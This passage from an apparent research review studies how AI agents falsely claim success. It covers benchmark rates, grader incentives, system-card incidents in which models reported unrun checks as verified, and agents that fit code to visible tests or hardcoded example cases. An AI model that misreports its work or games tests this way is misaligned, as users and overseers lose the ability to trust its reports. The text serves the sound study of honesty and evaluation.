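Advani also trained small statistical classifiers to detect false successes, as the judges had done. They count words and pairs of words, give less weight to those that appear in most transcripts, and learn from labelled examples which ones predict a false success. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data, the main version reached an AUROC of 0.83. On AppWorld, where it counted app calls instead of words, it reached 0.95. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better on either benchmark.

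An obvious objection is that the tau2-bench result is circular. Advani labelled false successes by looking for certain phrases in closing messages, and the classifier may simply have rediscovered those phrases. "Has been" and "successfully" are in fact its most important features. Advani reports three controls:

- Removing the 30 most important features lowered the AUROC on a random split of the data only from 0.940 to 0.939.
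- Training on the transcript without its closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- On AppWorld, the labels come from the status field and the features from the app calls, so the two have no text in common.

The first two controls make pure circularity unlikely on tau2-bench. The AppWorld control is weaker than it looks, because its test groups add up to exactly the 1,879 failed runs. The classifier therefore only separated false successes from honest failures, which anyone can do by reading the status field. The 0.95 doesn't measure how well it can tell which runs marked "success" really succeeded, which is what a company needs to know.

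The paper's practical comparison also needs correcting, because false successes were much more common in the judge's test set than in the classifier's. Advani reports that if a reviewer examines the most suspicious tenth of the runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. Advani also reports that 50% of the runs flagged by the classifier and 58% of those flagged by the judge were false successes, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of the runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even with perfect ranking, so much of the reported gap comes from the test sets. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and it still clearly favours the classifier.

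Even so, the classifier depends heavily on vocabulary specific to its training domain. It scored only 0.67 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the other way round. A simpler linear version improved from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83 after Advani added 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. Since such a tool takes about a millisecond per run, a company could reasonably use it to choose which runs to inspect, but would still need to check the database.

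### Robots that stop too early

Robot tasks are a harder test of an agent's judgment, because the agent gets no message confirming that, for example, a tower is standing. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two current agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated manipulation tasks, such as setting up a chain of dominoes or inserting a graphics card. Each agent used 13 different sets of commands for controlling the robot. The agent had to decide when to declare the task done, because reaching the goal didn't end the run, and it was never told whether the run was scored as a success.

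Of Claude Code's 117 failed runs, 96 (82.1%) ended in a completion claim, as did 78 of Codex's 110 (70.9%).

The agents often had the evidence they needed. After every command that moved an arm, the software returned fresh camera images. Bai and colleagues later gave a new instance of GPT-6 Astra the instructions and the last of these images. This judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, while accepting at least 95% of the true ones. The agents had made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

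The judge's success rate applies to 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers removed six where the last image doesn't clearly show the outcome, for example whether the robot had played the right tune, and one that neither agent solved. They had good reason to do so, but the finding that most false claims were visible in the last image therefore covers only tasks where that image shows the outcome. On the six tasks with unclear last images, an agent would have needed evidence from earlier in the run.

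In one example, Codex reported a chain of upright dominoes and added that "one blue domino fell during handling", but still declared the task done. The judge looked at the same picture and concluded that the chain was broken. Codex had noticed and reported the fallen domino but wrongly judged the task a success, so a careful user could have caught the error from the report itself.

Comparing this judge with those in Advani's study suggests that judges should look at the outcome and ignore the agent's account. But the two experiments also used different tasks and different judge models, and GPT-6 Astra is much newer than any of Advani's five.

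Bai and colleagues also added automatic checks of single actions, which told the agent whether a grasp or a placement had worked. Agents claimed success in 14 of 16 failed runs (87.5%) without the checks and 13 of 16 (81.2%) with them. When the software also retried failed actions, they claimed success in 15 of 20 failed runs (75.0%). The number of false claims stayed about the same, and the last percentage is lower only because more runs failed. Each action can succeed while the task as a whole fails, so checking the actions does not test the final claim.

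### A lower rate on similar tasks

In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found far fewer false successes in a similar setting. Their agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, attempting each three times. GPT-6 Astra in Codex falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15%). Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 (34%) in the researchers' own harness and 11 of 41 (27%) in Claude Code.

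Astra and Codex therefore appear in both robot studies, with rates of 15% and 71%. Part of the gap comes from attempts that ended before the agent could claim anything. Opus 5 in Claude Code reached a limit on time or tool calls in 18 of its 41 failed attempts, and these count as failures without a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false claim in the benchmark, but it made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts. Counting only failed attempts in which the agent gave a verdict, the rate rises to 48% for Opus 5 with either harness and to 18% for Astra.

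The way the agent reports its verdict may also matter. In Lyu and colleagues' tasks, the agent ends an attempt with a single command, in which it must state whether it succeeded. Bai and colleagues provided one command for declaring the task done and another for giving up. An agent that has tried everything but isn't sure of the result may choose "done" because it doesn't see itself as giving up. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the tasks differ in too many other ways for the two studies to settle it.

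### Forged confirmations

Unlike robot scenes, websites usually confirm that an action worked. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the confirmation is false. They built seven websites and 519 tasks, and ran each task once on the normal site and once with a deliberate fault that a competent user could recover from. In one family of faults, the site returned a normal success response but left the data on the server unchanged. An agent could discover this by reloading the page or opening the relevant record.

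In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return a purchase, received the forged response and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order. It completed the same task on the normal site. A reviewer reading the transcript of the faulty run would see a submitted form and a successful response, and nothing that contradicts the agent's claim.

Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of their 504 runs on sites with forged confirmations, with rates from 62% to 94% across models. The forgeries did not cause all of these failures, since the agents also failed many tasks on the normal sites. Even the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 28% of tasks there.

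Across all kinds of faults, 54% to 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed. Yin and colleagues also classified three quarters of the agents' failures as "belief failures", in which the agent chose to end the run before making all the necessary changes. Neither figure is strictly a rate of false success, since an agent can end a run without claiming that it succeeded.

When the researchers introduced the faults, human participants' first-attempt pass rate fell by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, while the six agents' pass rates fell by 18 to 28 points on the full set. The participants passed only 66.4% of the faulty tasks on the first attempt, so forged confirmations are difficult for people too. The agents were models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which their developers have since replaced.

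### Rates among runs, claims and failures

Most of the headline percentages in these studies are shares of failed runs, which suits researchers who want to know what agents do when they fail. A user who has just received a report of success wants to know how often such reports are false. The published counts allow a rough calculation of both figures, and of the share of all runs that end in a false report of success.

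| Agents and tasks | Share of all runs | Share of success claims | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline | 10% | 11% | 45% |
| Advani, retail | 10% | 12% | 47% |
| Advani, telecom | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Advani, AppWorld (older models) | 41% | 71% | 76% |
| Bai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 25% | 26% | 82% |
| Bai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20% | 22% | 71% |
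| Lyu and colleagues, Opus 5, researchers' harness | 17% | 27% | 34% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Opus 5 in Claude Code | 15% | 27% | 27% |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 4% | 5% | 15% |

The claim rates for the three customer-service domains are calculated as if every successful run also ended with a claim of success. The AppWorld row covers the two agent designs that Advani kept, and its last column leaves out failures without a status.

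The ranking of agents depends on whether false claims of success are measured as a share of failures or as a share of all claims of success. The rates for retail agents and the older AppWorld agents differ by a factor of 1.6 as a share of failures but by a factor of six as a share of claims, because the retail agents usually succeeded and the AppWorld agents usually failed. In the two robot studies, Claude agents claimed success in 82% of failures in one study and in 27% and 34% in the other, yet about a quarter of their claims of success were false in both. The models and tasks differed between the studies, so the match may be a coincidence.

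The share of failed runs that end in a false completion claim can rise while the number of false claims falls. When Bai and colleagues let Claude Code write short programs instead of issuing one movement at a time, failed runs fell from 38 to 22 of 90. The share of failures that ended in a completion claim rose from 71% to 86%, but the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19.

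## Why agents make unearned claims, and what retraining has changed

Developers build agents' language models in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a test program or another model. Either stage could teach an agent to claim that it ran checks when it didn't. These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies.

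### Graders that reward apparent success

Suppose an agent in training is fixing the shop's currency function and can run only 212 of the 240 tests. Reporting that all the tests pass scores 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches the false claim. Reporting that 28 tests did not run scores 0.7 for partial work. If the grader catches the false claim with probability p, that claim scores 1 − p on average, which is more than 0.7 whenever p is below 0.3. A grader that catches one false claim in five therefore trains agents to make false claims. Training favours whichever report has scored better, so the agent doesn't have to calculate any of this.

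A developer can change the incentive by rewarding honest reports more or by penalizing false claims that the grader catches. If an honest report earns h, an undetected false claim earns 1, and a detected one loses c, then a false claim has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of detection, p, is below (1 − h)/(1 + c).

| Reward for the honest partial report | Extra penalty for a false claim | The false claim pays if the chance of detection is below |
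|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

Raising the reward for honest partial reports gives the agent less reason to finish the work. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of getting the other 28 tests to run if it keeps trying, and it can still report honestly if it fails. If the honest partial report earns 0.7, trying adds 0.24 to the expected reward. If it earns 0.9, trying adds only 0.08, and even a small penalty for long runs would teach the agent to give up early and admit it.

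Some evidence suggests that models in training attend to what a grader can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the developer's tests of the model, quotes the reasoning of an early training version. The model was asked to write a social media post and listed the features that "the grader probably checks", although the task didn't mention grading. Anthropic concludes that at this stage the model "conceived of itself as prioritizing the appearance of task success over actual task success". It saw no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model, and misleading claims about success became rarer overall. The quoted reasoning shows that the incentive to satisfy a grader can shape how a model approaches a task, but not that this incentive produced false reports.

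Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an experiment on whether models admit to seeing leaked answers. Researchers gave Claude models problems whose answers could leak through badly set permissions, then checked whether models that had seen a leak said so. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention using it. This would fit if the label made admitting it seem to carry a larger penalty. The label may also have led some models to ignore the leaked answer, which would leave them with less to admit.

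### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues made a general version of the argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's attempts and the AI is trained to produce what they prefer. In their model, the evaluators see only part of each attempt and judge it by what they believe happened.

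The difference between what evaluators believe an attempt is worth and its true worth is either an overestimate or an underestimate. On average, therefore:

believed value = true value + overestimates − underestimates

Training maximises the value that evaluators believe the agent's behaviour has. If the resulting behaviour is worse than the best possible behaviour but evaluators rate it at least as highly, they must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less. Lang and colleagues call increased overestimation deceptive inflation. In one of their illustrations, an agent installs software and sends the error messages to a place where the user won't see them. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, where the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible. It might, for example, fill the screen with logs that the user didn't want.

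The shop example fits this formula if the work is worth 0.7 whatever the report says and the grader catches one false claim in ten. The false claim then leads to an overestimate of 0.3 nine times in ten (0.27 on average) and an underestimate of 0.7 the other time (0.07 on average). The average believed value is 0.7 + 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.9, which equals 1 − p.

The theorem concerns behaviour that is optimal for the evaluators' feedback, so it doesn't predict how often a real, imperfectly trained agent will mislead anyone. But it shows that careful and sincere evaluators are not enough to prevent misleading behaviour. Where they see little besides the final report, claiming to have verified a result is an easy way for an agent to raise their opinion of the rest of it.

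### One reward for a whole run

Many graders for coding tasks run hidden tests on the code without checking the agent's report. The usual training method then applies that single score to every step of the run. If an agent fixes a function by a lucky guess and writes "all 212 tests pass" without running them, the code still passes the hidden tests, and training reinforces the unverified claim along with the good edit.

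If a grader never looks at the report, an honest sentence earns the same score as a false claim after the same edit, so on average training favours neither. This explains why training with a single reward doesn't remove a habit of overclaiming, but not where the habit came from.

### Imitation of how people report work

The habit of making unearned claims could come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text written by people. People usually write "tested and working" after running a test, but the text seldom includes the test itself. The model can therefore learn to put the phrase at the end of a report without learning that a test has to come first.

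A test in Anthropic's Fable 5 card uses 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. A response fails if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. Mythos 5 avoided this in 87% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 95%. The prompts are harder than average because the researchers chose ones that an older model had failed.

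In these failures the model had no unfinished work to hide, which fits the imitation explanation. But Anthropic links these failures to Mythos 5's general tendency to attempt an answer rather than decline, which also led it to answer more factual questions correctly. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened that tendency, so the test can't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

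### Goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that matched the intended one during training and keeps pursuing it where the two differ. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 by training an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. An agent could likewise have learned to produce convincing reports if these mostly accompanied good work in training.

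An incident in the Fable 5 card suggests that overclaiming isn't only a response to weak graders. A user at Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks without executing the workflow, then announced that it was "Verified end-to-end". The user predictably ran the workflow at once, and it failed. Because the false claim was almost certain to be caught, a misplaced habit or carelessness is a more likely explanation than weak oversight.

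Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains evidence that rewarded shortcuts can spread. Some training tasks inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and it then guessed them in other tasks too. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. Nobody has traced false reports to particular training tasks in this way.

### Whether "lying" is the right word

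A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false. Whether an agent is lying depends on what, if anything, it represents as true when it writes the report.

The dispute began with the false claims by OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier, one of which was that it had run code on a laptop outside the chat. Part of the case for calling this improvisation is that the software around the model discarded o3's private reasoning after each turn. When a user later asked how it had obtained a number, o3 had no record of that reasoning and had to make up a plausible account. Chowdhury and colleagues offered this as one of several possible causes. It explains invented answers to follow-up questions better than it explains the first false claim, and it is a weak defence of an agent whose tool calls are still in its context when it writes the final report.

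Some false reports do come after the model has noticed a problem. The Opus 4.8 card describes a test in which existing code mishandles flawed data, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. The main failure Anthropic saw was that its models noticed the questionable logic but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic also lists "knowing fabrication" among the problems that surfaced in its analysis of Mythos 5.1's internal activity. Such analyses are uncertain evidence of belief, since Anthropic warns that its method for translating internal activity into words can hallucinate.

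Other false reports begin as mistakes. In one long session, a user asked Opus 4.8 to watch several proposed code changes and fix any failing tests. The model repeatedly reported that it was "babysitting" them, but the user kept finding failures first. It had started helper agents, but each one stopped after a single exchange, and the model treated them as still running. It then wrote itself a rule about the problem and broke it several times. More than a thousand turns after the first complaint, the user asked whether it was really babysitting, and it answered, "Honestly — no." The first of these claims looks like an honest error and the later ones are closer to negligence, so "lying" doesn't describe either well.

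The distinction matters because an agent can only admit what it can recognise as false. Claude models that had seen leaked answers nearly always said so when asked directly in a follow-up message. In another incident from the Fable 5 card, Mythos 5 reported a security flaw in a store of login credentials. When the user asked for proof, it found that its test session contained no events and conceded that "we never looked". The empty session confirmed this admission, but such admissions also need checking because models tend to agree with users who challenge them.

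### Training on tasks that cannot succeed

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, attributes part of the problem to fallible graders. A model can learn to sound confident or trick the grader, even when its reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. To address this, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, with obstacles such as broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them.

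Any claim of full success on such a task is false, so the chance of detection in the shop example would rise to nearly 1, and the developer can reward honesty without discouraging work that could have succeeded.

OpenAI compared the retrained GPT-5 with o3:

| What OpenAI measured | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks with an obstacle | 47.4% | 16.5% |
| Confident answers about an image missing from the prompt | 86.7% | 9.0% |
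| Deceptive responses in a sample of ordinary use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The largest improvement, by a factor of almost ten, came in a test with an obvious obstacle, a missing picture. In ordinary use, where the model usually has to detect the problem itself, the rate fell by a little over half. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in many ways besides this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect.

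### Confessions in a separate report

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried another approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025. After the model answers, they ask it for a second report, the confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer, so an agent that cheated on a test loses no reward by admitting it.

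This avoids the trade-off in the shop example, where a higher reward for honest partial reports weakens the incentive to finish the job. But a false claim in the main report can still earn its full reward. The user sees "all tests pass", and the truth is in a second document that somebody has to request and read.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. It broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. The total includes runs in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, partly because the model often confessed when asked even without it. In many of the remaining failures, the model had failed to detect that it had done anything wrong. Confession can't expose those cases, which would have included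 the early "babysitting" reports.

### Developers' own measurements

Anthropic's test of code summaries is the measurement closest to this report's subject. The researchers show the model a transcript of a coding session that went partly wrong, for example because tests failed or a requested feature is missing. The transcripts come from earlier training runs in which the original model had misled the user. The researchers present the session as the model's own work and ask for a status report or a description of the change. Some requests are neutral, while others begin with praise ("Looks like you did a great job!"). The model fails if it doesn't mention the problems, so the test counts omissions as well as explicit false claims.

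Anthropic gives failure rates of 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. It calls this a fivefold drop, but the figures differ by a factor of about seven and a half. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the Fable 5 card, gives 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures are consistent with the card, in which Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a small regression from Opus 4.8 and says that previous models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. The claim about previous models can't be true of all of them, since the rate for Mythos Preview was 27.6%.

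| Model | Dishonest summaries | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 27.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% | Digital Applied |

The same cards also describe how the models behaved when Anthropic's staff used them for real work. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used Claude to search 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version for clear problems or mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 uses, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3 it invented details it never observed. These counts are more likely too low than too high, because a reviewing model can miss false claims and many of the 886 uses may not have called for verification.

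In the most damaging example, Mythos 5 was monitoring the release of a change to a live system and reported no sign of errors. It had searched for only one kind of error, while 77,000 of another kind accumulated under a different name. It had run a real check, but the check covered too little to support its claim.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and their card reports mixed results. In Anthropic's automated audit, where one model puts another through simulated situations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. In real internal use, it still "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. It is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when it judges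 the falsehood fairly harmless.

### Low scores inside, high rates outside

Fable 5's 4.6% seems inconsistent with its result on OverclaimBench, where it gave a misleading report on 75% of the reviews it left incomplete. Both figures are shares of flawed work, so the denominators don't explain the gap, but differences between the tasks could.

In the summary test, the model describes another model's session. It hasn't chosen to skip anything, and it has no plan or earlier progress messages of its own to stay consistent with. In OverclaimBench, the agent decides during a long, tedious review which files to leave unread, then reports on that decision.

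Skipped work is also harder to report than a failed test. A failing test leaves an error message in the transcript that the model only has to repeat, while an unread file leaves no record. To disclose what it skipped, an agent has to compare the list of files with everything it opened over hundreds of steps, a check that agents seldom run. Retraining could make a model much better at reporting visible errors without making it any better at noticing what it didn't do.

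Session length probably adds to the difference between test results and real use. Anthropic calls its diligence tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of long sessions, where lapses in diligence are most likely. Even so, it considers the improvement in Opus 4.8 genuine and, in the later system card, expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use. Anthropic also acknowledges that its automated audit covers few very long tasks and few cases of several agents working together.

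A direct test would have the same model summarise its own long session and an equally long one by another model, with identical gaps in both. If it concealed the gaps only in its own work, the cause would be how agents treat their own decisions. If it missed them in both, better record-keeping in the harness would help more than further honesty training.

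## How much a check that was run can show

When an agent reports that "all 212 tests pass", the shop's owner still has two reasons to doubt her currency function. The agent may not have run the tests, and the tests may pass even if the function is wrong. A short calculation that combines both shows how confident she should be in the claim.

### What a verification claim is worth

The calculation needs three quantities:

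- s is the share of right results that the check passes.
- m is the miss rate, the share of wrong results that the check passes.
- f is the chance that the agent claims a pass without running the check.

It also needs two assumptions: that skipping the check has nothing to do with whether the result is right, and that the agent reports every failed check as a failure. If the result is right, the agent then claims a pass with probability (1 − f)s + f. The first term covers the runs where it did the check, and the second covers those where it didn't. If the result is wrong, the probability is (1 − f)m + f. By Bayes' rule, the claim multiplies the odds that the result is right by the ratio of the two:

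multiplier = ((1 − f)s + f) / ((1 − f)m + f)

Odds are the probability that the result is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner gives the agent's edit a 70% chance of being correct before she reads the report, and that 98% of correct edits and 40% of incorrect ones pass the tests. Of 1,000 such edits, 700 are correct and 300 are incorrect. If the agent always runs the tests, 686 correct edits and 120 incorrect ones pass, so an edit that passes has an 85% chance of being correct.

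If the agent skips the tests 30% of the time, it claims a pass for 210 right functions and 90 wrong ones without running them. The tests pass about 480 of the other 490 right functions and 84 of the other 210 wrong ones. In total, the agent claims a pass for 864 functions, of which 690 (80%) are right. The multiplier falls from 2.45 to 1.7.

Better tests can make up for only part of this. The top of the fraction can't exceed 1, and the bottom can't be smaller than f, because the agent claims a pass for every wrong result that it doesn't check. The multiplier therefore can't exceed 1/f. With f at 0.30 the limit is 3.33, so even tests that never made a mistake would raise the owner's confidence only from 70% to 89%.

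| Chance that the agent skips the check (f) | Belief if m = 0.40 | Belief if m = 0.10 | Belief if m = 0.01 | Limit on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 96% | 99.6% | none |
| 0.05 | 84% | 94% | 97% | 20 |
| 0.30 | 80% | 86% | 88% | 3.33 |

If the agent always runs the tests, lowering their miss rate from 10% to 1% cuts the chance that a function with a claimed pass is wrong from 4% to under 1%. If the agent skips them 30% of the time, the same improvement cuts that chance only from 14% to 12%.

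A reported failure is much more informative. Under the same assumptions, it multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − m), and f drops out because an agent that skips the check never reports a failure. In the example, the owner's belief falls from 70% to 7%. Reports on real work show a similar asymmetry. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the records. Nine reports claimed work that the records contradicted, but the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

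The value of s is below 1 because tests can reject correct results. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that many tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software issues, were so specific that they could fail a correct solution.

Both assumptions favor the agent. A stuck agent may be more likely to skip the check, in which case the skipped checks fall mostly on wrong results. If it skips 10% of checks on right functions and 50% on wrong ones, the claim raises the owner's belief only to 77%. Reporting some failed checks as passes has the same effect as a higher miss rate. If the agent misreports one failure in ten, m rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

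An agent can also skip a check by accident. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a guide for developers, warns that the model occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text when its step-by-step reasoning is switched off. The turn ends normally, but the call never runs. The rates of unread files in OverclaimBench can't be used as f for test runs, because running a test suite takes one command, while reading 240 proofs takes hundreds of steps.

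### Tests that an agent writes for its own code

The miss rate depends on the kind of mistake. It is 1 for the shared mistake described earlier, where the agent's function returns a wrong price and its own yen test checks for that same price. Ten more tests based on the same belief would also pass.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) measured how much agents' own tests leave out. The researchers asked two agents, GitHub's Copilot program with Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. The original table's behaviour served as the specification. In six runs, the agents chose their own checks and wrote between 1 and 11 files of unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code separately. The libraries then failed between 33 and 74 of the researchers' 222 tests, which operate the table in a browser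 as a user would. Only one agent had considered testing in a browser, and it decided not to because "the unit tests cover the logic".

Tests that existed before the agent started don't share its mistakes, but they can't cover a feature that nobody had built yet. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a pilot on five SWE-bench tasks in which two patches kept every existing test passing but lacked the change the user had asked for. The five patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, yet only one solved its task. Although five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, they show why passing all existing tests is good evidence that the agent broke nothing, but not that it fixed anything.

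### Examples that the agent can see

An owner can supply her own tests, such as a few prices with known conversions. These are independent of the agent's beliefs at first. Once the agent can run them repeatedly and adjust its code until they pass, it is using them to write the code, and they are no longer an independent check.

In ten of the tasks in *AgentSWE*, a coding agent had to build a complete agent from a written requirement, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. It could test its work on two example cases and see the scores. The researchers then froze the result and ran it on six unseen cases, and an LLM judge scored each run from 0 to 100 against the requirement. Eleven of the 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the visible examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 runs. A high score on the visible examples therefore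 did not indicate a better agent. One of the eleven had written the two example cases into its code.

Part of this gap arises because the unseen cases deliberately cover requirements that the examples leave out. Five other tasks avoid this problem by drawing both sets of cases from the same pool. On those tasks, the coding agents improved an existing agent by 13.1 points on visible cases but by only 1.8 on unseen ones. Some of that difference would appear even if the agents had not fitted their code to the examples, because the benchmark kept the version with the highest visible score, and luck usually inflates the best of several noisy scores. But Wang and colleagues also found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of those 25 runs. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched keywords in each task to prepared instructions for the categories it had seen. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible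 cases and fell by 15.1 on the unseen ones.

The examples did help the agents build. In a separate experiment on two of the tasks, scores on unseen cases rose by about 30 points when the coding agent had two examples instead of none. The owner should therefore give the agent some known prices and keep others back to test the result.

Hiding the tests' code is not enough if the agent can still see which tests pass. In the other twelve runs by Ma and colleagues, the agents could run the 222 tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. Eleven agents used the tests, and all eleven ended with 221 or 222 passes. The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In seven of these runs, the agent had written at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the page. The library lacked that function or contained a version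 that the page never called. "222 tests pass" was therefore true of the page but was not evidence that the library could sort. Ma and colleagues studied only one task, so the frequency may differ on others.

### Searches that find nothing

Many checks search for something that should not be there, such as a duplicate record or an overcharged customer, and pass if they find nothing. A broken search returns nothing whether or not the thing exists, so s and m are both 1 and the multiplier is 1.

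*"Not found" is not "does not exist"*, a practitioner's essay, describes an agent that had to check whether an event had happened. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results and wrongly told the user that the event never happened. It had put a person's display name in a filter that expected an ID number, and the service returned an empty list instead of an error. Another query had produced so much output that the software saved it to a file, which the agent didn't open before answering.

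A user can look at what a search finds, but can assess an empty result only by examining the query and what the search covered.

### Messages that overstate what a tool did

An agent can also run a sound search, read the output correctly, and still reach a false conclusion because the output is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* examines a research assistant that answers questions about a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One of its tools fetched at most 20 documents, so a search for the year 1920 reported "Found 20 document(s)" when the archive held 4,772 from that year. Another tool read only the first million characters of a document, but its output indicated that it had searched the full text.

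The 40 pairs of tool responses mentioned earlier, with and without their limits stated, come from this system. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, giving 1,200 answers. In a second experiment, the researcher wrote one false answer for each case and asked three LLM judges whether the tool's output supported it.

| What the message left out | Agents' overclaims, limits omitted | Agents' overclaims, limits stated | Judges accepting the false answer, limits omitted | Judges accepting the false answer, limits stated |
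|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the tool searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| How many results it cut off | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The agents' columns cover the 32 cases that played no part in tuning the grading rules.

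Even a careful judge could accept a false answer that agrees with a misleading message, such as "exactly 20 documents" when the message reports 20 documents. In the first three categories, judges accepted 92% to 95% of the false answers that agents had written from the misleading messages. Approval from a judge that accepts at least 92% of false answers can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1.09, so it provides almost no evidence here.

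Better instructions alone were not enough to make the judges reject false answers. Judges shown 46 of the agents' false answers accepted 96% of them when asked whether the output supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. When the judges were also given the missing facts, they accepted 61% under the first question and none under the second. A second reader needs information beyond the tool's message and must be asked whether the answer is true.

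The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating the limits, because some of the clearer messages also included instructions about what not to conclude. The cases all came from known defects in one system, so the rates don't show how common misleading messages are. Each agent had to answer from a single output, whereas an agent in ordinary use could search again.

Labeling the identifiers had little effect. Agents kept presenting document numbers as page scan numbers, even when the message labeled them as document numbers. The paper recommends that the software reject the wrong kind of number, so that catching the mistake doesn't depend on the agent noticing it.

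### Tools that return wrong results

A tool can also return a wrong value in a clear message. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools and counted how often 14 models repeated the wrong value in their final answers.

| Tool and task | What the researchers changed | Models repeated the error | Models repeated it where they were right without the tool |
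|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, 418 factual questions | The answer, to one that was outdated or easy to confuse with it | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent, summaries of 45 documents | One main claim in each summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program runner, 300 arithmetic problems | Every printed number, by up to a factor of two, with the sign reversed in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

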